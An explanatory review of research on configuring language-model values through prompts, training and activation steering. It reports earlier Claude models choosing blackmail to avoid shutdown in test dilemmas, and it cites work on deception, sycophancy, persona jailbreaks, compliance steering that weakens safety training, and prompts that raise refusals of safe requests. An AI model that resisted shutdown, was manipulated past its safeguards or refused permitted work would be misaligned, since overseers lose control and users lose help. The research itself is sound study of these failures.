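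Steering worked poorly on the smallest model. Both full vectors raised its scores in English but lowered them by about 1.6 points in Korean. Stronger steering can also be less effective. On Llama, doubling the strength of the prompted vector cut its average gain from 1.40 to 0.27. Steering also disturbs everything else the model computes at that layer, and for Qwen2.5-7B the researchers chose the highest strength that lowered its score on a general knowledge test by less than five points.

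Better evidence that the vectors affect behavior comes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that scores how often a player seeks power or acts unethically. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the prompted power vector raised its power-seeking score by 11.3%, and steering with the intrinsic power vector raised it by 6.6%. Both benevolence vectors lowered it by about 3%. The effects are modest but in the expected direction, and the task is quite unlike the chats that produced the vectors.

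### Do the vectors form Schwartz's circle?

If a model represents values as a connected system, the vectors for power and achievement should be close together, and both should point away from universalism. Han and colleagues tested this for what the intrinsic and prompted vectors have in common. For each value, they calculated a shared axis, the single direction that best fits both vectors. In the two-number example, it would lie between (2, 0) and (2, 2).

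They then reduced the ten shared axes to two dimensions, which kept 72.5% of the variation. The values clustered into Schwartz's wider groups, such as self-enhancement and conservation. The groups' positions matched his theoretical circle fairly well, with about 60 to 70% of the variation explained, and the individual values also matched it better than chance. They found no circle when they repeated the analysis on the directions in which the intrinsic and prompted vectors differ. The shared part is therefore the best candidate for a representation of the values themselves.

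Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested the circle more strictly, using about 26,000 questions with one answer that expressed a value and one that was neutral. They divided the circle into 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, so the theory predicts

similarity of two values = cos(18° × number of steps between them).

Neighbours should have a similarity of 0.95 and opposites −1. The table shows how well the ranking of the similarities measured in Qwen3.5-9B matched the predicted ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The base model has only learned to predict text, while the instruction-tuned version has also learned to follow instructions.

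| Source of the vectors | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Contrastive activation addition, which averages differences between paired answers | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Best method based on such contrasts | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Three methods that adjust a vector until it produces the desired output | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The methods in the last row steered the model about as well as the others. A vector can therefore make a model express a value even if the vector is not part of any organised system of values, and successful steering alone does not show that researchers have found the model's representation of the value.

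Instruction tuning weakened the circle, which is a problem because instruction-tuned models are the ones people give value prompts to. Even the best match to the circle was only moderate, and the reported p-values overstate the certainty of the results because the 190 pairs of values come from 20 vectors and aren't independent. Still, when a method's vectors matched the circle better, steering towards one value was more likely to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones.

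### Why do prompted values sound alike?

Prompted vectors promote a narrower vocabulary than intrinsic ones. Researchers can see which words a vector promotes by putting it through the model's last step, which turns activations into probabilities for the next token. When Han and colleagues did this for achievement, the prompted vector promoted words such as "success", "excellence" and "goals", while the intrinsic vector promoted more general words such as "work", "project" and "business".

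The researchers measured this breadth with normalised entropy, which is 0 if all the probability is on one token and 1 if it is spread evenly over all of them. The average was 0.31 for intrinsic vectors and 0.14 for prompted ones. Keywords picked up from the prompt explain little of this gap. The researchers tested this with prompts that described the relevant behaviour without naming the value. For achievement, the prompt described someone who seeks out difficult tasks and sets demanding objectives. Entropy for the prompted vectors rose only to 0.16.

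The effect on the text was much smaller. When the model was steered with intrinsic vectors, 36% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 34% for prompted vectors. There was a similar gap between unsteered answers written with and without a value prompt. With the prompts that didn't name a value, the gap on this measure disappeared, though by other measures the text was still slightly more varied with intrinsic vectors.

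Han and colleagues also used an automated method to describe what activates individual neurons, the small units inside a layer whose outputs add up to the layer's result. Some neurons specific to intrinsic achievement responded to mentions of personal projects, effort and setbacks. Neurons specific to prompted security responded more to words such as "warning" and "threat". But only 5 to 9% of the selected neurons had a recognisable connection to values, so these examples are weak evidence of what the rest do.

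Intrinsic vectors may have a broader vocabulary because they also capture the topics of users' questions. Without a value prompt, whether an answer expresses achievement depends heavily on the question. One example in the paper is an answer about how to get a higher salary. The intrinsic vector for achievement may therefore combine the value with the topics of work and money, which would explain why it promotes "business". Averaging over thousands of questions doesn't remove these topics if the questions that bring out the value are consistently about them.

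### What value prompts have in common

The clearest difference between prompted and intrinsic values appears when the intrinsic vector is subtracted from the prompted one:

difference vector = prompted vector − intrinsic vector.

In the two-number example, this is (2, 2) − (2, 0) = (0, 2). The difference vectors for the ten values had an average cosine similarity of 0.476, and their average direction accounted for 48 to 68% of the variation among them. They should have little in common if each prompt affected only the value it named. Prompting a model to value tradition therefore changes its internal representations in much the same way as prompting it to value excitement.

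Han and colleagues think this common component makes a model comply with instructions. They tested this by steering along it in tasks unrelated to values. Models became better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translations, but hardly any better at strict data formatting, which they seemed unable to do reliably. The steering also weakened the models' safety training, making them much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

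The method used to build the vectors makes a component like this likely. When a value prompt is in place, any answer that expresses the value also obeys the prompt, so the prompted vector includes whatever distinguishes obeying from not obeying. The intrinsic vector is built without such an instruction. So the result doesn't measure how much of a value prompt's effect comes from compliance. It does show that complying with a value prompt looks similar inside the model whatever the value is, and that adding this component can change behaviour in other tasks.

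Compliance can't fully explain why prompted vectors still raised PVQ scores once the overlap was gone. No value prompt was present during steering, so a model that had only become more obedient would have had no instruction to favour any particular value. The leftover vectors must also contain something about the particular value, or else make the model agree with portraits in general. The words they promote support the first explanation. For achievement, the leftover vector promoted "achievement", "milestones" and related words in Russian and Chinese. It may contain a strong association with the name of the value, which would help with a questionnaire more than with a free-form answer.

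### Can prompts move a model along a trait?

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed a similar method for character traits such as sycophancy. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which applies the method to 53 traits, researchers use one prompt to tell the model to show a trait and another to tell it not to. They then sort the responses by whether they express the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

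Chen and colleagues found that prompts encouraging a trait move the model's activations along that trait's vector before the model writes anything, and that the position along the vector helps predict how strongly the response will show the trait. Some of this is expected, because the vectors are derived from contrasting prompts. Still, developers can use the position as a warning of a prompt's effects before the model answers.

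*Neural Transparency* (2025) used persona vectors to measure how strongly participants' system prompts activated different traits. The participants' predictions correlated with the measured activations for all 15 traits analyzed, so the activations reflected what people thought they had written. But the predictions were significantly too high or too low for 11 of the traits. People tended to overestimate desirable traits and underestimate undesirable ones. An operator who writes a value prompt may likewise activate traits they didn't have in mind.

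These scores come from the last token of the system prompt, so they show how the model has processed the prompt rather than what it will do. A model must represent cruelty to understand a prompt that mentions it, whether the prompt describes a cruel character or forbids cruelty. A high score is evidence about behaviour only if it predicts what the model later writes.

Han and colleagues compared their value vectors with persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness. As expected, the benevolence vectors were more similar to both than the power vectors were. But the prompted power vector had a similarity of 0.23 with altruism, compared with 0.03 for the intrinsic power vector. Power and altruism have little in common as values, so the overlap is probably due to the prompted power vector and the altruism vector both coming from prompts. This fits the finding that prompted vectors share a component.

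### The Assistant Axis

Value prompts also have to displace or at least change the model's default persona. *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) maps where that persona lies among the characters a model can play. The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to each play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a swarm. In each role, the model answered 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, under each of five prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers. The researchers kept the answers in which the model played the role and averaged their activations to get a vector for each role.

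The researchers then looked for the directions along which the characters varied most. The main direction was very similar in all three models. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end, fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at the other, and the default assistant was close to the extreme on the consultant's side. This led to a simple definition:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average of the role vectors.

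Steering models away from the assistant persona made them play roles more completely. When prompted to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, an experienced software developer. The prompt alone had got Qwen to take on the job but not the identity, much like the agents that knew about Paul but answered as Claude.

Part of the axis exists before assistant training. The researchers had both the base and assistant-trained versions of Gemma, and the main directions were almost identical in the two. Base models steered towards the assistant more often completed sentences about themselves with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant. The default persona seems to draw on types of helpful people that the model had already learned from text.

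### Which conversations move a model along the axis?

The researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations for each of four subjects and gave the tested models no persona. In coding and writing conversations, the models' internal representations stayed close to those of the default assistant. Persona drift, a move away from that default, appeared in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, especially when users revealed emotional distress or pressed the model to describe its own experience.

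The content of a user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change in position since the previous reply. The model's position therefore depends more on the latest message than on its previous position, although each message also reflects the conversation so far. This suggests that a prompted persona needs continuing support from the conversation.

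In one example, a user told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its activations moved away from the assistant persona. They moved further when the user asked about the character's background, but returned when the user asked for ordinary explanations and practical advice. By the end, Qwen refused a harmful request in half of the attempts, though it had consistently helped with earlier ones. Ordinary requests also weakened fictional characters in experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues.

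To stop models from moving too far, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. If a model falls below it, the software adds just enough of the axis to bring it back:

new activation = old activation + (minimum − current position) × axis.

For example, if the minimum is 5 and the current position is 2, the software adds 3 units. If the position is above 5, it changes nothing. The researchers applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around safety training, without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. In replayed conversations with distressed users, the models still offered support but also encouraged the users to seek contact with other people.

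The axis measures how far a model is from its default persona, but gives little information about which values it has moved towards. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. A cap might therefore weaken both a power prompt and a benevolence prompt, if both move the model away from the default. Researchers would still need value vectors to tell these prompts apart.

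### Has the model adopted the value or obeyed an instruction?

If a model has adopted a value, the prompt should activate the same mechanism that produces the value by default, and that mechanism should also affect choices the prompt doesn't mention. The overlap between intrinsic and prompted vectors and the circle formed by the shared axes both support this reading. If the model is only obeying the prompt, it should do something similar for any value it is told to express, and the common component suggests that it does.

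The two readings are compatible. The prompt probably works as an instruction, and the model carries it out using some of the same knowledge of values that it uses by default. This would explain why the shifts are orderly and human-like, and why they sometimes do not change the model's decisions, as in the experiments on risk-taking.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studied models prompted to play historical figures. The prompts reliably produced answers in character, such as a model playing Darwin in 1882 denying that it knows about DNA, without substantially changing the model's internal representation of what is true. A power prompt that begins "Imagine that you are" also invites the model to pretend, so its effect may be similarly shallow, although the study didn't test values.

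Other conversations have a larger effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They then gave the model scripted conversations, including one in which an assistant ends up describing itself as a god. On questions related to the conversation, true and false answers switched sides along this direction. Answers to basic science questions mostly stayed where they were.

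In a scripted argument about whether AI is conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the model took each side. This looks more like switching roles than changing beliefs. The direction changed much less after stories that were clearly fiction, which may be why the Darwin prompts had so little effect. It also depended on the model already having spoken in the role, so a value prompt might change a model's internal representations more after many replies in character than at the start.

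These flips are a problem for value vectors too. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction separating ethical from unethical answers flipped when the user announced "opposite day" and the conversation included examples of reversed answers. In some conversations, steering along the same direction could also have opposite effects at different points. Han and colleagues built their vectors from answers to opening messages, so we can't assume the same vectors would measure a value correctly fifty messages later. An apparent loss of the value could just mean the model had begun to represent it differently.

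### What can these methods miss?

Adding one fixed vector to a model's activations only roughly imitates a prompt. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte tried to turn the activations from one prompt into those from another, adding a fixed vector made the model's answers more like those it gave under the second prompt. But to come close to reproducing how the second prompt organised the activations, they needed a transformation that also mixed dimensions. Their prompts asked about topics such as emotion and artistic style, and value prompts may be simpler. If they aren't, a fixed vector captures only part of what a value prompt does.

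Value vectors also depend on what the model has written. A judge sorts the responses by their text, and researchers average the activations over the words in each response. The vector may therefore partly reflect that the model has just written "success", rather than whatever led it to choose the word. Han and colleagues tested whether vectors computed from only the first five tokens still worked. In Qwen2.5-7B they were almost as effective as vectors from full responses, so the direction is present before the model has written much. In Llama they were far weaker, and the intrinsic vector had no positive effect.

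Most of the models are also much smaller than the leading ones. Han and colleagues mainly tested models with up to 8 billion weights, though they repeated some tests on models with up to 32 billion. The models in *The Assistant Axis* are larger, but none used step-by-step reasoning. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, representations changed most in the largest Gemma model and hardly at all in the smallest. Results from small models could therefore be misleading about how deeply prompts affect large ones.

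Steering an unprompted model also can't show what produces the shift when a prompt is present. Researchers could test this by keeping the power prompt and running the charity game with the intrinsic power vector subtracted, then again with the common compliance component subtracted instead, but none of these studies did so. If only subtracting the power vector made the model give the money away as often as it does without the prompt, and the model still followed other instructions, that would be good evidence of an adopted value. If only subtracting the compliance component had that effect, obedience would be the better explanation.

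## Do values set by training or steering hold better than prompted ones?

Training can make a value hold without a prompt, and some kinds of training carry over to situations very unlike the training examples. But light training changes an assistant model's replies much less than a prompt does, and steering often makes replies worse.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a chosen set of examples. This changes the model's weights, so the effects are present in every new session. Fine-tuning requires examples and computing time, and often a separate version of the model for each value. Activation steering doesn't change the weights, but it requires access to the model's internals for every reply. A prompt requires neither training nor access to the internals, and an operator can rewrite it in a minute.

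### The same values, prompted and trained

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with training for 15 values, including honesty, empathy and deception. For training, they took pairs of replies from existing training data and kept the pairs in which only one reply expressed the value. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in a pair more likely, always treating the reply that expressed the value as the preferred one. The prompt simply told the model to express the value.

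Each model then wrote 6,360 texts on political topics, and another model listed the values each text expressed. The table shows how often the texts expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values.

| Models | No change | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 1.4 to 1.9% | 1.2 to 1.9% | 5.4 to 10.5% | 18.7 to 27.4% |
| Five models trained to follow instructions | 2.7 to 3.0% | 16.2 to 53.8% | 3.9 to 4.5% | 21.5 to 56.4% |

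Base models didn't follow the prompt, presumably because they hadn't been trained to follow instructions. In the other models, the prompt accounted for nearly all of the shift, and training added a few percentage points.

The comparison favours prompting, because the test counted exactly what the model was prompted to produce. The DPO training was also mild. One setting controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour, and Arora and colleagues used a common default for their main results. When they loosened this constraint, the share of texts expressing honesty rose from 25% to 59%, with the prompt also in place.

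More thorough training may reverse the result. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models to have 11 characters, including humorous, caring and malevolent ones. The training used a written description of each character, along with text in which the model reflects on itself. They report that this training shaped the models more effectively, and with more control, than system prompts or steering.

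### What else changes when a value does?

Arora and colleagues found that training a model for one value also shifted related values, as value prompts do. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and models trained for justice also expressed fairness. Negative values were hard to instil in models that already had safety training. When trained for deception, these models expressed transparency and accountability most.

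All 15 values made the models more likely to validate the user and express empathy. Arora and colleagues call this sycophancy, but their test measured human-like language, not whether a model drops a correct answer to please someone. They cite stronger evidence from Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained models to be warmer and found more sycophancy and factual errors.

It's hard to predict which values carry this risk. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 rated 3,602 values by how likely each was to make a model sycophantic if training rewarded it too heavily. It rated only 15 as strong drivers of sycophancy and only 114 as free of risk.

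Models also refused harmful requests more often after the researchers induced empathy, honesty or legality, and less often after they induced violence or deception. Creativity reduced refusals more than violence or deception did, which an operator who wanted livelier writing probably wouldn't expect. The researchers measured these refusals with both the training and the prompt in place, so training may not account for all of the change. Scores on general knowledge and maths tests barely changed.

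### Training on a values questionnaire

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to answer a questionnaire differently also changes its judgements elsewhere. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and recorded how three small models rated each from 1 to 6. For each value, they then trained a copy of the model to rate that value's statements 1 and all others as before. A control copy went through the same training with no ratings changed.

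On statements the models hadn't seen, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. So the training was more selective than a value prompt, which tends to shift the whole circle of values. This is partly because the training data was designed to keep the other values unchanged.

The harder test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who has just got out of debt refuses a friend a large loan. A model that cares less about security should be readier to blame the person who refused. For each post, GPT-4o had labelled the value at stake, the verdict that fits a strong commitment to it and the verdict that fits a weak one. The researchers calculated

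gain = change in P(weak-commitment verdict) − change in P(strong-commitment verdict) + 0.5 × change in P(remaining verdict),

where P is the probability the model gives to a verdict. They also tried DPO and steering with vectors built from the same statements.

| Model | Questionnaire training | DPO | Steering, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.1% | 1.1% | −0.8% and 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | −3.6% | 0.7% and 1.0% |
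| Qwen3 8B | 18.5% | 0.3% | −0.4% and 1.2% |

Questionnaire training worked best, but its effect was modest. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from the strong-commitment verdict to the weak one counts as a 20% gain, so even Qwen3's average gain is equivalent to moving about 9 points. Training in the other direction, to give a value the top rating, had an even weaker effect. The models already rated most values highly, so there was little room to raise them. This weaker effect matters to operators, who more often want to strengthen a value than to remove one.

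The effect also depended on the value. Power carried over in only one of the three models, and conformity in none. Nie and colleagues noticed that about three quarters of their conformity statements used words such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", which describe restraint more than action. When they had GPT-4o rewrite the statements as things a person does, conformity began to carry over in all three models. Rewriting the self-direction, benevolence and universalism statements to describe restraint weakened those values. The learning-style personas of Wang and colleagues also carried over better when their wording named an available action, so trained values and prompted personas seem to share this dependence on wording.

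When Nie and colleagues trained three models to value achievement less, all three scored lower in the MACHIAVELLI text games. Training them to value power less had no consistent effect on how much power they sought. Steering with Han and colleagues' power vectors did change power-seeking in the same games. Those vectors came from ordinary chats, whereas Nie and colleagues trained on ratings of short statements about wealth, authority and recognition. The material used to define a value may matter as much as the choice between training and steering.

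### When does alignment training carry over?

Companies train values into their assistants on a far larger scale. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Each dilemma gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option after different kinds of extra training.

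| Extra training | Amount | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies written under a value prompt | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The value prompt in the third row told the model to be transparent, respect rules and oppose deception. The researchers used it to generate training examples and deleted it before training, so the model learned to reply without the prompt as it had replied with it. The assistant behaved well in all the training examples, but the prompt led it to explain its reasons, and the examples with those explanations worked much better. A developer can therefore use a value prompt to make training data and then drop the prompt.

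Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test score but didn't reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Training the model on examples of giving advice did improve the audit results, even though the user, not the model, faced the dilemma in those examples. The full procedure also had Claude rewrite each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

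In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of training on the constitution survived later reinforcement learning, so a trained value can last through further changes to the weights, which a prompt alone cannot achieve.

However, trained values partly depend on the default persona. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of these dilemmas when the AI had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. A persona prompt could therefore weaken trained values by replacing the default persona.

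Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about the same company's models, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method, training on cases like the test, generalised badly. They found better methods only after many attempts, and they acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations.

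Other results are more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, benchmarks already measure these faults, and a value such as honesty has to guide choices that no benchmark covers.

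Examples of good behaviour may generalise unpredictably because they are compatible with several values. A model that learns to give away the 15 shekels could be learning generosity, or only that its trainers dislike selfishness. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they trained on beforehand. Explaining the value first seems to determine which value the model learns from the examples.

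### Is steering stronger than a prompt?

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compares steering to one-line persona prompts on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
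| Recognisable types, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked as well as the prompt for general dispositions, but not for characters that require knowledge. Values are closer to dispositions, and power-seeking was one of the behaviours where steering had the largest advantage over the prompt. One possible reason is that safety training teaches a model to resist requests to seek power, and steering involves no request.

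Steered replies scored much lower than prompted ones for both relevance (44 against about 80) and coherence (49 against about 88). Stronger steering lowered both scores further, and beyond a moderate strength it also weakened the target behaviour. The scores are averages over all the trials, so a carefully chosen strength would probably do less damage.

Better methods reduce the drawbacks of steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that varies steering strength from token to token to imitate a prompt's effect. The best version beat prompting on persona traits in all three models tested when coherence was taken into account. The method was less successful with ordinary instructions, and its simplest versions couldn't reproduce the effects of every type.

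Damage from steering can also go unnoticed. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that a standard test of instruction following did not detect the early stages of incoherence. It also found that text became incoherent sooner when researchers strengthened a trait than when they suppressed one, so steering may be better suited to suppressing a trait than to giving a model a new value.

### Can training stop a model from adopting a persona?

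In their work on persona unlearning, Li and colleagues targeted five personas that a developer might not want prompts to bring out: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. Their method combines ideas from steering and training. They had each model answer the same questions as the unwanted persona and as a desirable counterpart, and found the direction in the activations that separates the two. They then changed the weights to reduce

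penalty = max(0, position under the unwanted prompt − position under the counterpart prompt + margin),

where position is measured along that direction just before the model replies. A second term keeps the rest of the activations similar to the counterpart's, so that the model still has a sensible answer to give.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. A forgetting score of 100 means prompts no longer produce any sign of the persona. In the attack, another model rewrote each prompt five times, and the researchers counted only the attempt that brought out the persona most strongly.

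| Persona | Forgetting before | Forgetting after | Forgetting under attack | General ability (68.7 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100.0 | 75.5 | 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.8 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 64.3 |

The removal also held over five-turn conversations and, for the impolite persona, in four other languages. Some older methods only appeared to work. One scored 73.7 for forgetting impoliteness, but its output was so degraded that the judge could assess only 19 of 250 replies.

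Training can therefore make a model much less likely to adopt a particular persona, though its general ability drops by a few points. The model still readily adopts other personas, and Li and colleagues deliberately preserved its ability to play the desirable counterpart. A developer could perhaps use the method to suppress a power-hungry persona while still letting operators prompt for honesty, but none of the five personas was defined by a Schwartz value.

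### Where each method wins

A prompt works better when an operator wants a large, immediate and reversible change in an assistant model, or a highly detailed character. Training works better when the value has to persist without the prompt or in a new session, and trained values generalize most when the training material is varied and explains the reasons for acting well. Steering can match a prompt on broad traits, but it needs closer monitoring because it can degrade the model's replies.

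Prompts and training both become unreliable when a new task offers no obvious way to act on the value as the prompt or training data described it. It is still unclear whether a trained value resists drift and argument better than a prompted one, because none of these studies ran the comparison needed to find out. Researchers would have to give copies of one model the same value by each method, match its initial strength, and put every copy through the same long conversations and objections.

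## Can a system prompt be relied on to configure a model's values?

A system prompt can reliably push a model in a general direction, such as towards more caution, but it gives an operator much less control over how far the model moves and what else changes. The wording of a prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave.

### What would count as reliable?

An operator who writes a value into a system prompt treats the prompt like a setting on a machine. A thermostat set to 21 degrees should warm the room to 21 and stop there, in January as well as in October. It shouldn't affect the lights, and its display should show the current setting.

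A company that tells its sales assistant to put honesty first needs much the same from its prompt:

- **Effect:** the assistant mentions product faults more often.
- **Amount:** it doesn't list every trivial flaw.
- **Contexts:** it behaves the same way in French, or forty messages into a conversation.
- **Side effects:** it doesn't become rude or stop recommending products.
- **Verification:** the company can confirm that the model received the prompt.

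Value prompts clearly change what models say about their values, and do so immediately. The other four conditions are harder to meet, and how strictly a prompt must meet them depends on how much harm a failure would do.

### Better judgement or just more caution?

Suppose an operator tells a model to prioritise preventing harm, and it then refuses more dangerous requests. The model may have become better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method for studying yes-or-no decisions. It uses two measures:

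discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(90%) is 1.28. Shares below 50% give negative values, so z(20%) is −0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

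Here is an invented example of a model before and after a change of prompt:

| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 0.22 |
| After | 90% | 20% | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 | −0.22 |

The prompt halves the model's failures on unsafe requests but doubles its refusals of safe ones, and the model is no better at telling the two apart. An operator who tested only unsafe requests would see the drop in failures and conclude that the prompt had made the model safer.

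Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. They wrote prompts for each priority at three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. The vague prompts only named the priority, the explicit ones specified when to apply it, and the most detailed ones also specified what to do in uncertain cases. They gave 13 models the same requests under these prompts.

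The prompts mainly moved the criterion. The priority named in the prompt had a partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor explains after removing the variation other factors explain) of 0.286 for the criterion and 0.080 for discriminability. All 13 models were more willing to refuse under the prompts about refusing than under those about answering. For a model with average discriminability, switching from the prompts about answering to those about refusing would raise refusals roughly from 74% to 81% of unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% of safe ones.

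Clearer prompts didn't help models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Average discriminability was 2.36 with vague prompts, 2.35 with explicit ones and 2.41 with the most detailed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More detailed prompts did make the models steadily more willing to refuse. The choice of model affected discriminability far more than the prompt did (partial eta squared = 0.914). An operator who needs better judgement about harmful requests should therefore probably look for a better model before rewriting the prompt.

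Prompts also changed other behaviours in the intended direction, but often modestly. Models asked for clarification in 47% of responses when the prompt told them to prioritise it, and in 32% under the other prompts. For refusals, the figures were 21% and 16%.

The study provides little evidence about the strongest models individually. Because of cost, the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. The set shared by all 13 models included eight unsafe requests, so a single different answer would change a model's refusal rate by more than 10 percentage points. The overall pattern is better supported, because it also appeared in the ten open models that answered all 850 requests. The response labels are less reliable. A small model assigned them, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 69% of 105 responses from the three strongest models.

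These prompts named safety priorities rather than Schwartz values, but value prompts could easily have the same problem. A prompt to value security might make a model more cautious about everything without making it better at recognising real risks.

### Do prompts move a model towards the right answers?

Researchers can judge whether a shift is the right size only if they know where it should end. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, used the World Values Survey, a large international survey of people's beliefs and values, as the target. They gave four models 101 of its questions for 13 countries, and mentioned the country in one of three ways. The user said they were from the country, the prompt told the model to answer as if it were from there, or the prompt asked how someone from there would answer.

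The researchers calculated two numbers, both based on distances from 0 to 1:

shift = distance between the prompted and unprompted answers

gain = distance from the unprompted answer to people's answers − distance from the prompted answer to people's answers

A positive gain means the prompt moved the model closer to the people in the survey. Suppose everyone in a country answers 2 on a four-point scale, the unprompted model answers 1, and the prompted model answers 4. The shift is 1, the largest possible. But the model moved past their answer and ended up two steps from it instead of one, so the gain is (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33.

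| Model | User is from the country: shift, gain | Model answers as if from there: shift, gain | Model predicts someone's answer: shift, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166, 0.007 | 0.193, 0.031 | 0.261, 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150, 0.018 | 0.192, 0.019 | 0.209, 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168, 0.038 | 0.216, 0.059 | 0.238, 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169, −0.007 | 0.216, 0.020 | 0.255, 0.034 |

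The persona prompts in the middle column moved answers by about 0.2, but brought them only 0.02 to 0.06 closer to the answers of the people they represented. Much of the movement was therefore too large, in the wrong direction or on the wrong questions.

Asking for a prediction worked better than asking for role-play in every model except Claude, where the gains were equal. Role-play apparently drew out less of the models' information about people's values than prediction did. To learn how Jordanians would answer a question, a researcher should probably ask a model to predict their answers rather than role-play a Jordanian.

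The prompts worked best on well-known contrasts, especially religion. Jordan, Egypt, India and China were among the countries with the largest gains. Results were weak for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the necessary adjustments were smaller. For these three countries, about a quarter of Qwen's scorable predictions improved and about 40% got worse. Models also predicted trust in institutions poorly. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated it in India and underestimated it in China, where it was high.

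Users often reveal where they are from, and an operator's value prompt would also have to work despite the effect this has on answers. In the first column, a user who only mentioned a nationality, without asking for different treatment, shifted the answers by 0.15 to 0.17. Some of this effect came from the researchers translating the questions, which alone shifted the answers by 0.11 to 0.14.

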